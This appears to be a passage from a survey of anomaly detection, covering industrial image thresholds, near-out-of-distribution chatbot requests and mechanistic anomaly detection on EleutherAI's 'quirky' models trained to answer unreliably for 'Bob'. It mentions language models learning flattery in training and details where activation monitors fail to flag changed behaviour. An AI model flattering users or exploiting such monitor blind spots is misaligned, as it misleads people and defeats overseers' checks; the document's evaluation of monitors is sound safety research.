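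SuperAD originally set its thresholds by maximising F1 on labelled test images. SuperADD, the improved version by Roming and colleagues, instead takes the 95th percentile of scores on held-out intact products and multiplies it by a fixed factor. Its developers used the public split for benchmarking, so the hidden splits better estimate its performance on new images of the same eight products. Images from other factories may differ more. *ISP-AD*, which introduces images of screen-printing defects collected partly on a factory floor, warns that most public datasets favour ideal imaging conditions and therefore make detectors look more widely applicable than they are.

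### A new topic and a new request

Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) reported in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* that pretrained language models were near perfect at detecting out-of-domain text. Such text comes from a different domain, as when a system for news is given film reviews. A bank's chatbot, however, more often has to notice an unfamiliar request about a familiar topic.

A trivial detector shows why this is harder. Suppose a chatbot's training data consist of three messages: "what is my card limit", "freeze my card" and "send money to my sister". The detector's anomaly score for a new message is the share of its words that don't appear in any of the three.

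| New message | Status | New words | Anomaly score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "show my card limit" | ID: asks for the limit | show | 0.25 |
| "raise my card limit" | OOD: no training message asks for a change | raise | 0.25 |
| "will it rain on Sunday" | OOD: different topic | all five | 1.00 |

The score easily picks out the question about rain, but it can't distinguish an unfamiliar request from a new phrasing of a familiar one. A language model can do better because it represents "show" and "raise" differently. But it also represents many harmless differences, such as politeness and sentence length, and without OOD examples a detector has no basis for giving this difference more weight. The problem is similar to the one Ren and colleagues described for Mahalanobis distance, where ordinary variation in a thousand directions obscures a clear change in another.

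Balachandran's 2026 results show the same pattern for topics rather than chatbot requests. The best AUROC without OOD labels was 0.927 for newsgroup messages against film reviews, but 0.595 for messages about Mac hardware against other newsgroup messages. The ID data also changed between these tests, so the smaller difference in topic doesn't account for all of the drop.

A near-perfect result on out-of-domain text is useful to a company that wants its chatbot to ignore questions about the weather, but it is weak evidence that the detector will catch unsupported requests that resemble supported ones. As with pretrained image networks, the "unseen" text in these tests may be absent only from the in-distribution data, since pretraining may have included similar text.

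### Unusual activity inside a language model

A detector can also monitor how a language model arrives at an answer. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano introduced in 2022, flags unusual internal activity in a model. It is meant for cases where people can't easily check the answer. The detector first records the model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute, on a fit set of questions where people trust its answers. It then flags later questions on which the activations differ from those recorded on the fit set. People don't have to know in advance what might cause the model to behave differently.

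To test the idea, the research group EleutherAI trained "quirky" language models whose answers depend on a person named in the prompt. The model should answer as accurately as it can if the prompt starts with "Alice:" and follow an unreliable rule if it starts with "Bob:". A hypothetical rule for addition is to ignore carried digits, so Bob would correctly answer 46 for 12 + 34 but give 32 instead of 42 for 17 + 25. EleutherAI's actual tasks included arithmetic, city populations, science questions and judging whether a text is positive or negative.

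In this test, prompts with Alice are normal and prompts with Bob are anomalous. The fit set contained only easy questions with Alice, while the test used hard questions with both names, so the difficulty also changed between fitting and testing. In December 2023, EleutherAI reported an average AUROC of 0.95, and close to 0.99 on the tasks where the models had learned the strongest quirks.

EleutherAI later remarked that a detector could achieve perfect accuracy on this task just by checking for the name "Bob". Such a detector doesn't need to run the language model, and the test couldn't distinguish it from one that recognised Bob's reasoning.

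### Unfamiliar names

In a harder version, EleutherAI used 16 names that called for Alice's behaviour and 16 that called for Bob's. The fit set included only four of the Alice-like names. The test used 12 other names from each group, so a detector that only checked for familiar names would flag every test name and have an AUROC of 0.5.

EleutherAI tested this version with the language model Mistral 7B. Among detectors that judged each prompt without any other test data, Mahalanobis distance on the activations had the highest average AUROC, 0.87. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) used the same detector and language model in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* and found that the extra names made detection harder or no easier on every task except modular addition. This suggests that the specific names had contributed to the earlier scores.

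The new names don't remove the cue entirely. During training, the language model had to learn which names called for Bob's rule, so its activations may represent whether a name is Bob-like. A detector could respond to that representation without detecting any difference in how the model calculates its answer.

Mistral hardly learned to answer differently for Bob on modular addition, yet several detectors separated the two groups of prompts almost perfectly. Since there was little unusual behaviour to detect, the detectors were probably responding to the names in the prompts.

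Johnston and colleagues also scored questions separately according to whether Alice's and Bob's rules gave the same answer. On Mistral, Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC across the tasks of 0.828 when the answers agreed and 0.790 when they differed. A monitor based on this distance would therefore flag many correct answers. That may be acceptable, because Bob's correct answers still come from an unreliable rule, but the AUROCs don't measure how well the detector finds wrong answers.

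### No detector for every model and task

Johnston and colleagues compared a wide range of detectors on Mistral 7B and the more capable Llama 3.1 8B. Some detectors used activations directly, while others used attribution, which estimates how much each attention head (a component of a layer) affects the choice between "yes" and "no". The researchers tried using sparse autoencoders to split activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They also repeated each question after suggesting "no" as one answer and measured how much the model's answer shifted.

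The table gives AUROC for three of the detectors on six of the tasks. Two of the detectors use Local Outlier Factor, the density comparison from the class-split tests. The third, quantum entropy, finds directions in which the test activations vary more than those of the fit set, then combines distance along those directions with Mahalanobis distance.

| Task | Mistral, quantum entropy | Mistral, Local Outlier Factor on activations | Mistral, Local Outlier Factor on attribution | Llama, quantum entropy | Llama, Local Outlier Factor on activations | Llama, Local Outlier Factor on attribution |
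|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.982 |
| City populations | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.909 | 0.538 | 0.581 | 0.479 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 1.000 | 0.846 | 0.853 | 0.622 | 0.583 | 0.537 |
| Positive or negative text | 0.975 | 0.658 | 0.432 | 0.789 | 0.488 | 0.659 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.814 | 0.513 | 0.957 | 0.571 | 0.558 | 0.553 |
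| Science questions | 0.637 | 0.619 | 0.642 | 0.386 | 0.572 | 0.410 |

Addition is saturated for all three detectors. On Mistral, attribution did far better than activations at detecting Bob's behaviour when the model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, but worse on positive and negative texts. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector was effective across all models and tasks.

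However, Llama hadn't learned to answer differently for Bob on the hemisphere, sentence and science tasks, so there was no quirk to detect, and its low scores in those three rows don't show a failure. Johnston and colleagues say they excluded such cases, but the published average of 0.791 for quantum entropy on Llama matches the individual scores only if all three are included.

A fairer comparison uses only the five tasks that have quantum-entropy results and on which both models had learned the quirk: addition, subtraction, multiplication, city populations and positive or negative text. On these, quantum entropy averaged 0.995 with Mistral and 0.865 with Llama. The whole gap comes from the last two tasks, because quantum entropy scored perfectly on the arithmetic tasks with both models. The most serious failure is with Llama on city populations, because the model did behave differently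 and none of the three detectors scored above 0.581.

The science task also had a flaw. Over 99% of the correct answers were "true" in the easy questions used to fit the detector, and over 99% were "false" in the hard test questions. Ordinary test questions therefore looked very different from the fit set, whichever name they contained. Johnston and colleagues suggest that this shift may have contributed to the poor scores. The shift alone can't explain them, because the city population task had a similarly extreme one and quantum entropy still scored 1.000 there with Mistral.

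Quantum entropy's strong results also depend on analysing the unlabelled test prompts as a group before scoring them, which the other two detectors in the table don't do. The anomalous prompts all share one quirk, so together they can create a noticeable direction in the activations. A monitor that has to stop the first anomalous answer has no such group to analyse. EleutherAI adds that grouping may be less useful if every anomaly is of a different kind.

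Agreement between detectors also doesn't provide much extra confidence. Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of Mahalanobis distance and Local Outlier Factor on activations were correlated at 0.97, and those of Mahalanobis distance and a detector that counted previously unseen sparse-autoencoder features at 0.99. These detectors tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so running all three would probably add little protection. The correlation with an attribution-based detector was lower, at 0.60, but averaging its scores with those based on activations didn't improve the results in EleutherAI's tests.

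### From trained quirks to naturally arising behaviour

Researchers can calculate an AUROC for quirky models because they know which prompts should trigger the unusual behaviour. This is hard to know for behaviour that arises naturally, such as the flattery that Johnston and colleagues say ordinary training can produce in language models. Flattery may have no single trigger, may vary in strength and may already be present in answers that people trust. If it is present in those answers, it would be part of the fit set and the detector would score it as normal, like the leaked memos in Balachandran's document test.

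The high scores on quirky models show that a detector can sometimes find a change in a model's internal activity without seeing examples of it. They don't estimate how often it would find a natural change, because each model was trained to make one clear switch between two ways of answering. The failure on city populations shows that a model's behaviour can change while these detectors score its activations as normal, so the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that nothing has changed.

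Johnston and colleagues think the methods may be useful where mistakes do little harm, but that high-stakes uses need better detectors and tests closer to the intended task. EleutherAI also tried images altered to mislead a classifier, a kind of anomaly that the model hadn't been trained to produce. Mahalanobis distance on activations detected these images with an AUROC of about 0.8 in an ordinary image classifier, but did no better than chance in one trained to resist them.
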